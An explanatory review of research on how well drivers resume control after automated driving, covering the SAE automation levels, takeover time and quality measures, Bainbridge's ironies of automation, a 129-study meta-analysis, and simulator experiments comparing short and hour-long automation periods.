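# How well drivers take back control after long periods of automated driving

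## What a takeover involves and how its quality is judged

Some cars can drive themselves for part of a journey and then return control to a person who has been doing something else. Researchers call this return to manual driving a takeover. They want to know how soon drivers regain control and how well they then drive. They published little about takeovers before 2012 but have published a good deal since, mostly from studies in driving simulators.

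A driver is watching a film on a tablet while the car steers and holds 100 km/h on a motorway. A crash blocks the lane ahead, and the car can't handle it. Seven seconds before impact, about 195 metres away, the car beeps three times and shows a message on the windscreen. The driver looks up, puts down the tablet, finds the wheel and pedals, and checks the road and then the mirror. Seeing a wreck in front and a lorry in the next lane, the driver decides to brake and pull out behind the lorry, does so, feels the car drift too far across the new lane, and steadies it. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, put 57 drivers through much the same scene in a simulator, with a memory task in place of the film.

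The beeps and the message are the takeover request, the car's signal that the driver must resume control. The seven seconds are the time budget, the time between the request and the moment the car would reach the hazard or its own limit. Watching the film is a non-driving task, the term for anything the driver does while the car drives. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the event itself if there is no request, to the driver's first effective input, which here is pressing the brake. Takeover quality is how well the driver drives after that, judged by collisions, safety margins, braking, steering and checks of traffic. If the driver keeps watching the film, the car may attempt a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop.

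McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, divide the driver's work into physical, visual and cognitive parts that happen in parallel. The driver moves their hands and feet to the controls, looks at the road and then scans it narrowly or widely, and works out what is happening and chooses an action. The slowest part delays the rest, and this can be the physical part. For example, a driver who is eating may know what to do before finding somewhere to put the food. After the first input, the driver keeps acting, judging the effect and correcting. On this account, a driver avoids the crash by completing the whole process within the time budget and choosing an action that works.

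### Who has to notice what

Some takeovers begin without a request from the car. The car may lose track of the lane markings without detecting the problem, so it gives no signal. A driver can catch this kind of silent failure only if they are already watching. Noticing a silent failure while supervising, responding to a request after looking away, and driving well afterwards are separate demands on a driver, and they vary with the kind of car.

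The standard scale for describing what the driver and the car must each do has six levels, from 0 to 5, and is set out in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to step in with little notice. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives and watches the road, and the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. According to a summary that SAE International issued with the first edition of the standard, the human driver monitors the surroundings up to Level 2 and the system does so from Level 3 upwards. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss, says more bluntly that if you're expected to pay attention, you're still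 driving. From Level 4, the car no longer relies on a driver as its fallback.

A Level 2 driver has to notice failures that the car does not signal. Drivers typically miss them because of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. At Level 3, the driver has to respond to takeover requests. However, McDonald and colleagues' summary of the levels says that requests guide Level 3 transitions "except during automation failures", and a driver watching a film is unlikely to notice a failure that the car has not detected.

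A safety operator is paid to watch a self-driving test vehicle and intervene when it errs. The operator has the same job as a Level 2 driver, whatever level of automation the developers are aiming for. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had such an operator. All of these people must also drive well once they take control, but findings about how fast people react to an alert do not carry over to people who must notice a problem without one.

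### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

A shorter takeover time doesn't always mean a better takeover. Suppose two drivers get the same request to take back control. One brakes hard after a second and a half and swerves into the next lane without looking. The other leaves the controls alone for four seconds, checks the mirror, and then changes lane smoothly with room to spare.

Takeover times average a little under three seconds across studies and are easy to compare. However, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automation Aftereffects* that research has not shown takeover time to predict whether the driving afterwards gets worse. A late start does no harm if the driver then responds quickly and suitably. Takeover time still matters when there is little of it, since a driver who takes five of the seven seconds available has two left for everything else. Liang and colleagues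 also note that a driver may achieve a quick start by braking hard, which is uncomfortable and forces the drivers behind to react.

In the studies reviewed by McDonald and colleagues, more factors affected the quality of driving after a takeover than affected takeover time. The time budget, repeated exposure to takeovers, silent failures and handheld tasks affected both. The form of the request, the driving environment, tasks that leave the hands free, the level of automation, trust, fatigue and alcohol also affected the driving afterwards. A tired or drunk driver may therefore take the wheel about as quickly as anyone else but then drive badly.

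Liang and colleagues found a related split between response time and quality in 466 simulator takeovers. Drivers with a better grasp of the traffic around them responded sooner, especially in their reflex actions. Quality depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what a driver can do and what the situation demands. I would treat this result cautiously, partly because the drivers rated their own capacity after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. The automation had also been running for only 30 to 60 seconds each time.

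Takeover times are also hard to compare across studies because they are defined differently. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, collected 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers. Thirty measured how long drivers took to switch the automation off, and 25 measured the time to the first manoeuvre. The threshold for a manoeuvre ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees of steering-wheel movement, and from 0.036 to 10 per cent of brake-pedal travel.

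The design of the switch also affects the measured takeover time. Pipkorn and colleagues used a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, a test car that seems automated to the participant but is secretly driven by a person. In their car, this person steered from the back seat, and participants thought he or she was a safety driver. Participants had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds to end the automation, so every takeover time from that car includes 0.6 seconds unrelated to the driver's alertness. A difference of a few tenths of a second between two studies may therefore reflect the design of the switch rather than how the drivers performed.

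### The usual measures of quality

Researchers have measured takeover quality less often than takeover time. Cao and colleagues excluded 21 papers from their review for lacking an objective measure of quality, and only seven for lacking a measure of time. The table gives the most common quality measures and one check of traffic that the review classifies under time. The counts come from the review, and many papers used several measures.

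| Measure | Papers (of 71) | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 7 | Whether the car hit anything | Near misses; crashes are also too rare in small experiments to separate good drivers from lucky ones |
| Minimum time to collision | 17 | The fewest seconds left before impact, if car and obstacle both held their speed | Traffic behind and alongside; any change of speed |
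| Maximum acceleration | 7 lengthwise, 5 sideways | How hard the driver braked, sped up or swerved | Whether the situation called for it |
| Spread of lane position | 19 | How much the car wandered in its lane | Whether it should have been in that lane; a necessary lane change can look like wandering |
| Steering reversals | 8 | How often the driver turned the wheel one way and then back | Whether the corrections helped; the count depends on the angle and time window the researcher picks |
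| Time to first side-mirror glance | 3 | When the driver first checked the next lane | Whether the driver took in what was there |

Drivers can also rate their own takeovers, but Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which these ratings did not match the path the car took.

These numbers need a baseline, ideally from drivers who meet the same hazard while driving manually. People also brake hard in ordinary emergencies, so hard braking after a period of automation does not by itself show a poor takeover. McDonald and colleagues concluded that drivers respond in a similar way in both cases, but with a delay after automation.

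### Situation awareness and the loop

A mirror glance is an indirect sign of whether the driver knows what is going on, which nobody can record directly. This knowledge is usually called situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as perceiving the things around you "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The driver in the film example sees the lorry, understands that it occupies the lane the car needs, and expects it to have passed in two seconds. Another driver might look straight at the lorry and see it, but not understand that it is in the way or predict when it will have passed.

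Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, build on Endsley's definition to define "out of the loop", a phrase researchers had used loosely for years. They are a working group from universities, carmakers and public bodies in Europe, North America and Japan. In their scheme, a driver who controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop. One who only monitors while the car drives is on the loop. A driver who does neither is out of the loop, as is one who steers by hand without paying attention. They treat these states as regions on a continuum, and they count drivers as monitoring only if they understand how the situation will develop, not if they are just looking at the road.

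Level 3 automation is designed to let drivers be out of the loop, which would be misuse at Level 2. Merat and colleagues leave open whether these drivers can safely return straight to steering or first need to monitor the driving for a while.

The concept of being out of the loop can lead to circular reasoning. Merat and colleagues allow researchers to assume that drivers were out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than they do in manual driving. But then being out of the loop cannot also explain the worse response. Merat and colleagues also ask for separate evidence of monitoring, which in practice mostly means eye tracking. This helps, although a gaze record shows only where the eyes pointed. They wrote at the time that the supposed harm to drivers' ability to intervene was a common suggestion "currently without concrete evidence".

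### Bainbridge's argument

Concern about people taking over from automation predates self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck, where an operator watches automatic controls and takes over in abnormal conditions. She argued that a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator to watch the automation and do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate.

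That leftover work takes manual skill, which decays without use, especially the sense of how much to do and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of watching, the experienced operator may be a novice again. When the process goes wrong, he can also no longer easily tell whether the plant is at fault or his own correction was clumsy.

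Knowledge of how the process works also fades without use. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned on manual ones, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge called this knowledge working storage, which consists of the predictions and decisions an operator has already made about what the process is doing. It takes time to build up, so operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once doesn't have time to do this.

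Bainbridge thought the operator could not keep up by watching. She cited vigilance research from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Operators take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation has left them less skilled and with more to work out. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

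Bainbridge's argument relies on other people's evidence rather than an experiment of her own. Some experiments from that period support it. Merat and colleagues recount studies in which pilots outside the control loop were slower to detect changes in how the controls behaved, and recovered less well, than pilots who had kept flying by hand. Drivers have some advantages over plant operators. Many still drive by hand on most trips, and they can learn more about a road by looking through the windscreen than an operator can learn about a reactor from a row of dials. But drivers have seconds to respond, while plant operators often have minutes. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response instead of a manual takeover. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

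If her argument holds in cars, drivers coming out of automation should handle a hazard worse than drivers who have spent the same time driving by hand. The times need to match because driving by hand is tiring too. Drivers coming out of automation should react later and also be worse at steering and keeping their distance. Those who know least about the surrounding traffic should do worst, and more time before the hazard should help them. Drivers supervising the system should miss more silent failures the longer it has run without one. People who let the car do most of their driving should get worse at driving by hand, and improve again with practice. Some of these predictions could fail while others hold, because the argument combines separate claims about skill, knowledge and attention.

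### How long is "long"?

They also occur over very different periods. Within one drive, "long" means anything from a few minutes to an hour. In that time, a driver can become inattentive, get drowsy or lose track of the traffic. Drivers don't forget how to drive that quickly, although Pipkorn and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the fine coordination of eye, hand and foot gets slightly worse. If a driver watching a film loses track of the traffic within the first minute or two, the rest of the film cannot make that any worse, and the driver will do as badly after five minutes as after fifty. Finding no difference between short and long periods would then be evidence against tiredness as the cause, but not against lost awareness.

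Over weeks to months of use, drivers learn what the system can do and may come to trust it too much. They also get practice at takeovers, so longer use could make their takeovers better or worse. Merat and colleagues listed behaviour after longer use among the open research questions.

Bainbridge's claims about manual skill and long-term knowledge concern years without practice, so an afternoon in a simulator or on a test track cannot test them. Pipkorn and colleagues, for example, studied only people who had driven at least 5,000 km in the previous year, so these drivers' skills were in regular use when they were tested after a quarter of an hour of automation.

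## How quickly drivers take over: a review of 129 studies

Drivers in a widely copied early experiment also had about 15 minutes of automation before they had to take over. In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) varied the time budget to find out how late a car can issue a takeover request.

### Five seconds against seven

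The drivers were 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator, travelling at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and didn't need watching, and gave them bursts of a visual search task on a screen. During one of these bursts, the car ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash in the lane, just as a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the drivers had five seconds before impact and half had seven. The middle lane was empty, so they could stop or steer round the wreck. A separate group drove the same road by hand and met the same crash without a warning tone. After exclusions, 28 drivers remained in the automated group and 13 in the manual group.

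With five seconds to take over, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With seven seconds, they first braked after 3.10 and first steered after 3.65. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of research on time budgets, reports that the first input of either kind came after an average of 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 with the longer one. Drivers given the two extra seconds therefore waited about 0.8 seconds longer before acting, which left about 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre.

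Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time react faster but generally worse. Three drivers in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved on to the hard shoulder. Peak acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² in the five-second group and 5.7 m/s² in the seven-second group. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder for a car in the blind spot.

The evidence for this trade between speed and quality is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the difference in acceleration between the two budgets was not statistically significant. The gap between automated and manual driving was much larger and was significant at both budgets, with manual drivers averaging only 2.9 and 1.8 m/s². However, the manual drivers had been watching the road while the others were looking at a screen, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of automation and distraction.

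### Pooling the experiments

For *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) gathered all the studies they could find up to December 2018, including theses and posters. They included studies in which people had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, and took over from Level 2 automation or above in response to a request or an event on the road. They excluded studies in which the request and the event came at different moments, because they could not tell which one the driver had responded to. This left 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. Only five of the studies used a real car.

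Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The range is wide because the experiments gave drivers very different tasks. In one, drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took an average of 19.8 seconds. The overall mean would have been higher if researchers had run more experiments with countdowns and fewer with emergencies.

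To explain the differences, Zhang and colleagues first compared conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a handheld device, and averaged the results across studies. Because little else differs between such conditions, these comparisons are good evidence of cause, but each included only 4 to 17 studies.

The review also correlated takeover times with 18 features of the experiments across the whole set of studies. This uses more data but makes it hard to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. For example, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering took 2.66 seconds on average, while drivers who only had to steady the car on a straight road took 3.43 seconds. Experimenters tended to put the harder decisions in urgent scenarios, and the urgency probably explains the faster times.

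Finally, they fitted a regression that estimates the effect of each feature while keeping the others constant, and allows for some studies having slower times overall. It uses the logarithm of takeover time, so each feature multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. The coefficient for holding a device is 0.231, and e^0.231 is about 1.26, so drivers holding a device take about 26 per cent longer to take over.

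The regression's reference case is an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other traffic to consider. The estimated average takeover time in this case is 2.15 seconds, rising to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device. Having to allow for other traffic as well multiplies the time by 1.20, to about 3.25 seconds.

### What makes takeovers faster or slower

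The table compares the within-study differences with the changes the regression gives for the reference case. An asterisk marks comparisons based on five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Difference within studies | Difference in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| More time (a longer budget, or low urgency instead of high) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
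| Visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s* | not included |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |
| Request of any kind instead of none | −0.58 s | not included |
| Sound added to the request, or used instead of a visual signal | −1.41 s* | −0.51 s |
| Vibration added to the request, or used instead of a visual signal | −1.41 s* | −0.35 s |
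| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s* | +0.43 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | not compared | −0.53 s |

Both methods show that handheld devices clearly delay takeover. The regression estimate is smaller partly because its reference case is urgent. In a low-urgency takeover averaging 3.43 seconds, the same 26 per cent increase would add about 0.9 seconds.

Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, found a similar pattern when they pooled Level 3 studies. They measured each effect in standard deviations, which describe how much times vary. Takeovers took 0.63 standard deviations longer when drivers had to put something away, and 0.33 longer with visual tasks than with non-visual ones. How closely the task's mental demands resembled those of driving made a difference of only 0.10. Occupied hands therefore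 seem to delay the first input more than the kind of thinking the task requires.

A purely mental task may not delay the takeover. In *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), 37 drivers supervised a hands-off Level 2 system in a simulator, sometimes while doing a memory task that left their eyes free. When the car ahead slowed sharply, the task had no consistent or substantial effect on when or how well they took over. The researchers suggest that braking behind a slowing car is largely automatic, and that a mental task could do more harm when the driver has to plan a lane change.

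The form of the request also matters, because drivers looking at something else can miss an icon but still notice a sound or vibration. More elaborate requests have not made takeovers much faster. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, indicating where the hazard was did not shorten takeovers, although it might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

Practice makes the overall average look better than it should. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Many of the 520 averages therefore include people who had just practiced taking over, unlike drivers whose cars rarely require it.

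The review does not cover how long the car had been driving itself before the driver took over, which many papers did not record. The next section describes experiments that varied this duration.

### The slow drivers behind the average

An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is well within a six-second time budget, but collisions depend mostly on the slowest drivers, and takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues repeat an earlier review's warning that considering only the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population.

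The spread of takeover times also grows with the average. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation across the 397 conditions that reported both. The 2013 experiment shows the same pattern. When the budget rose from five seconds to seven, the standard deviation of the first braking time rose from 0.34 to 0.66 seconds. A condition that slows the average driver by half a second may slow the slowest drivers by much more.

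A worked illustration shows how large the tail could be. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let the mean m be 2.72 seconds and assume a standard deviation s of 1.5 seconds between drivers. The bell curve for the logarithms then has a variance σ² and a centre μ given by:

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) ≈ 0.266, so σ ≈ 0.515

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.868

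The share of drivers who need more than t seconds is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies above (ln t − μ)/σ. This value is 1.79 for six seconds and 2.78 for ten, so about 4 per cent of drivers need more than six seconds and about 0.3 per cent need more than ten. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres every second.

| Takeover time | Drivers who need longer (illustration) | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
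|---|---|---|
| 2.38 s (median) | 50% | 86 m |
| 2.72 s (mean) | 40% | 98 m |
| 6 s | about 4% | 217 m |
| 10 s | about 0.3% | 361 m |

Ten seconds is also the key figure in the rules for eyes-off cars, which a later section covers. Three drivers in a thousand is a small share, but a large fleet could have many thousands of takeovers a day.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumed spread and shape of the distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 seconds instead of 1.5, about 6 per cent of drivers would need more than six seconds and about 1 per cent more than ten. If the standard deviation stayed at 1.5 seconds but the times themselves followed an ordinary bell curve, fewer than one driver in a million would need more than ten. The average alone is not enough to tell which of these assumptions is closest to the truth.

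Published averages also leave out some of the worst cases. Researchers had no takeover time to include for drivers who did not react at all, and if the car reached the wreck after seven seconds, they could not record a nine-second takeover. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot be used to estimate crash risk or to set general guidelines for a safe time budget. They point out that accidents may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

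### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Drivers with a longer time budget usually start later, even though they could start just as soon. Zhang and colleagues explain this by drawing on research on braking in manual driving, which distinguishes how quickly people can act from how quickly they are motivated to act. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. The review that Eriksson and colleagues cite found that drivers took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer when under no time pressure.

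This distinction may also explain why age had no clear effect. Reactions slow with age, but the six studies that compared age groups found no consistent difference, even though some groups' average ages were as far apart as 20 and 70. Older drivers may choose to respond promptly even when they don't have to, or become less absorbed in the other task. Age may still matter in some conditions. In one unhurried takeover after reading, listed in the time-budget review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers averaged 4.33 seconds and younger drivers 3.61.

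The size of the budget effect varies a good deal. Goodridge and colleagues cite two earlier estimates, in which takeover time rose by 0.27 and 0.33 seconds for each extra second of budget. The table shows the six experiments in Liang and colleagues' overview that compared budgets and reported exact averages, beginning with the 2013 experiment.

| Speed | Time budgets tested | Average takeover times | Budget recommended |
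|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s | at least 7 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
| 110 km/h | 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s | 8 s |
| 97 km/h | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s | 7 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s | at least 8 s |
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s | 15 s |

In the 2013 experiment, each extra second of time budget lengthened takeovers by about 0.4 seconds. In each of the other five, an extra second added 0.13 seconds or less on average across the full range of budgets, and in one of them drivers with more time were slightly faster. In the experiment with four budgets, takeover time rose as the budget increased to 11 seconds, then fell with a longer budget. Drivers evidently use some of the extra time if they have it, but their takeover times don't keep rising in proportion to the budget.

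Takeover time is therefore a poor measure of how much time drivers need. A driver who has fifteen seconds and takes over in four might have managed in two. If the driver has only five seconds and brakes after two, they may not yet know what is in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average should not necessarily be a design target. They would prefer engineers to give drivers more time, using longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles.

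### How much time is enough?

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles in a paper that first appeared as a preprint in 2025, and found recommended time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The experiments used different hazards, drivers and measures of success. One team looked for a budget that was both safe and efficient and settled on ten seconds. Another asked older people about their experience and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15. Speed also matters, since one study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

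The review therefore favours budgets that adapt to the situation. The car would predict how long this driver will take to respond, then add a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Across ten of the experiments, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budget was on average 6.00 seconds longer. Liang and colleagues infer that the best length for this extra time, or buffer, may be two to three times the takeover time. Most of the budget would then come after the driver's first input, a period that takeover time does not measure.

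The six-second average buffer, however, partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test, because in eight of the eleven experiments in the overview, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. Adapting the budget also requires the car to predict takeover time before it sends the request. Without a generous margin, a prediction that is right on average would still leave the slowest drivers too little time.

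Liang and colleagues also hypothesize, for others to test, that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then get worse. They suggest that safety and driving quality stay high beyond the peak, and that the decline comes mainly from inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver. But very early requests could also be dangerous if drivers took them for false alarms and ignored them.

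### Studies that measured quality

The 2019 review's main limitation is that it measured takeover time, not takeover quality. Shi and Bengler's study has the same limitation, and they warn against drawing any conclusions about quality from their results.

Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, did include measures of takeover quality. They pooled 51 experiments on Level 3 takeovers and found that non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, particularly when the task placed the same demands on the driver as driving did. They found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets made takeovers worse. Giving drivers additional information during the takeover had no effect in the forms tested so far.

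Individual experiments since then have continued to show the trade-off between speed and quality that Gold and colleagues described. In a study by Goodridge and colleagues, drivers with three seconds before a collision responded faster than drivers with five, but steered more erratically. The pooled evidence may look weaker because researchers measure takeover quality in many different ways.

Crashes would be the most direct measure, but few studies report them. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers, all of which gave takeover times. Three-quarters of the average times fell between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. Only eight papers gave crash data, and four of those recorded no crashes. In the other four, crash rates ranged up to 60 per cent, depending on the time budget, the task and where drivers had been looking.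 In one experiment, 45 per cent of the drivers whose gaze patterns the researchers classed as high-risk crashed, compared with 15 per cent of the low-risk group. In another, which tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, the probability of a crash levelled off near zero once drivers had more than ten seconds.

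## An hour of automation against ten minutes: the simulator experiments

Automation will probably be most useful on long motorway drives, where a driver may have been watching a film for an hour when the takeover request comes. In most experiments, the request comes after a few minutes. Few researchers have run hour-long trials, because each one occupies the simulator for a long time and may yield only one takeover. The long trials so far suggest that drivers respond half a second to a second later after about an hour of automation than after ten minutes or so. Results are mixed on whether those drivers then drive worse.

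### An hour between two short periods

Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019), in *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, put 30 people in a moving simulator for three periods of automation, each ending in a takeover request. For everyone, the first and last periods lasted ten minutes and the middle one lasted an hour. The drivers watched a film of their choice throughout. At each takeover, the researchers measured reaction time, driving quality and drowsiness.

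After an hour of automated driving, drivers reacted later, swerved more sharply and were drowsier than after a short period. *Getting back in the loop* (Portron, Perrotte and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment that shares an author with this one, gives the delay as 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h covers about 15 metres.

The sharper swerve may result from the delay rather than from clumsier steering. According to Soares and colleagues, the takeover requests in this experiment came without a specific cause or visible cue. If the obstacle appeared only afterwards, a driver who was slow to take over had less time to steer round it and had to turn harder.

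Every driver went through the periods in the same order, so the takeover after the hour was always their second. Because drivers get faster with practice, comparing the hour with the first ten minutes would hide some of the harm. Comparing it with the last ten minutes would exaggerate the harm, since drivers had practised twice by then.

Averaging the two short periods removes part of the problem. Suppose the hour adds d seconds to the takeover time, while practice saves p₁ seconds between the first and second takeovers and p₂ seconds between the second and third. The measured difference is then:

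hour − average of the two short periods = d − (p₁ − p₂)/2

Practice cancels out if it speeds drivers up by the same amount each time, but it usually helps most at the start. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. If the drivers here also got a second faster after their first takeover and no faster after that, a measured delay of half a second would mean a true delay of a full second. In that case, the fixed order would make the hour of automation look less harmful than it is.

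Expectation could have the opposite effect. A driver whose first request came after ten minutes might have expected the second at about the same point and stopped waiting for it when it didn't come. The slow response after an hour would then partly reflect surprise. Varying the order between drivers or testing each driver only once would help separate these explanations.

Comparing long and short automation also can't show whether a driver would have been safer after an hour of driving by hand.

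### Four groups, four durations

Portron and colleagues tested whether takeovers get steadily worse as the automated period gets longer. They avoided order effects by assigning each driver to only one of four groups, which had 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes of automation. Each driver did the whole drive twice, with a ten-minute break in between.

The drivers were 51 students (52 in the abstract), aged 18 to 35 and 22 on average. They sat in a static simulator with three 24-inch screens. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex, distance driven per year and a questionnaire score for how easily people get drowsy, rather than assigning drivers at random. Average drowsiness scores still ranged from 6.5 in the five-minute group to 9.9 in the 45-minute group.

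The drivers all watched the film *Aquaman* on a screen to the right of the steering wheel, with no clock in view, while the car drove at 113 km/h. They knew that a request to take over would come at some point. When it came, the car ahead braked from 113 to 33 km/h in 5.5 seconds, which left the driver 8.3 seconds to avoid a collision. The researchers removed all other traffic, so the next lane was free. They also switched off automatic emergency braking, which in a real car might have prevented some of the crashes or made them less severe.

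The table gives the results. The crash counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the takeover times exclude drives that ended in a crash.

| Automation before the request | Drivers | Crashes, first drive | Crashes, second drive | Average takeover time, first drive | Average takeover time, second drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13 | 2 | 2 | 3.21 s | 3.27 s |
| 15 minutes | 13 | 0 | 0 | 3.47 s | 3.52 s |
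| 45 minutes | 13 | 3 | 4 | 4.07 s | 3.67 s |
| 60 minutes | 12 | 1 | 2 | 4.51 s | 4.18 s |

Crashes did not rise steadily with duration. The 45-minute group had the most crashes and the 15-minute group had none. Drivers who had watched for five minutes crashed slightly more often than those who had watched for an hour.

Fourteen drivers crashed once each, more than a quarter of the sample. All 14 had managed two practice takeovers with much less time to respond. They had 4.95 seconds after 30 seconds of automation, and 3 seconds after about three and a half minutes. The description of the practice phase doesn't mention a film. Even a short period of automation with a film may therefore be enough to make some drivers miss a request they could otherwise handle easily.

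### Does takeover time rise steadily?

Portron and colleagues concluded that performance does not vary linearly with duration. The crash counts fit this conclusion, but the takeover times from the first drive look nearly linear.

The researchers compared the four groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether any group tends to have higher values than another. Takeover time on the first drive did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.097). However, the test does not take the order of the groups into account. The result would be the same if the slowest drivers had been in the 15-minute group, so the test is a weak way to look for a steady rise.

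A straight line fitted to the published average times for the first drive rises by about 0.023 seconds per minute of automation, or roughly 1.4 seconds over an hour. If duration made no difference, a slope at least that far from zero would occur by chance in about one experiment in a hundred. This calculation assumes that the times roughly follow a bell curve and uses only the 45 drivers who did not crash. On the second drive, the line rises by about 0.8 seconds over an hour, and chance could easily explain that slope.

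Portron and colleagues found much the same when they combined their groups into two, one with less than 30 minutes of automation and one with more. On the first drive, takeover times averaged 3.35 seconds in the shorter-duration group and 4.33 seconds in the longer-duration group, a significant difference (p = 0.019). On the second drive, they averaged 3.41 and 3.94 seconds, and the difference was not significant. The researchers decided to combine the groups after seeing the trend, so the first result is weaker evidence than its p-value would normally provide.

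On the first drive, eye-tracking glasses showed that drivers took an average of 0.92 seconds to look at the road after five minutes of automation and 1.25 seconds after an hour. The time between that first look and their first action increased more, from 2.24 to 3.27 seconds. Neither measure differed significantly across the four groups, but the pattern suggests that most of the extra time came after drivers had looked up, while they were working out what to do.

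### Is 15 minutes the safest duration?

The drivers who had 15 minutes of automation had no crashes and behaved most alike, so Portron and colleagues suggest that a limit of between 15 and 30 minutes might be sensible. They add that training, the drivers' condition or the scenario may explain the differences.

Luck doesn't explain the lack of crashes in one group very well. If the 14 people who crashed had been spread across the four groups at random, one group would have had no crashes only about 3 per cent of the time. But duration wasn't necessarily responsible, because everyone in a group also reached the same point in the film at the same time.

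The 15-minute group watched fight scenes in the minute before each request. The 45- and 60-minute groups watched dialogue before the first request and a fight before the second, and the five-minute group watched storytelling and then suspense. A gripping or emotional scene could affect how readily people respond. Portron and colleagues cite earlier work in which positive emotions shortened takeover times but the level of excitement made no difference.

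Drivers crashed in 6 of the 51 drives that followed a fight scene and in 8 of the 51 that followed another kind of scene, so dividing the scenes this way doesn't explain the crashes. A particular scene could still have mattered, or how much the film absorbed particular drivers. Starting the film at a different point for each driver would have separated its effect from that of the duration of automated driving.

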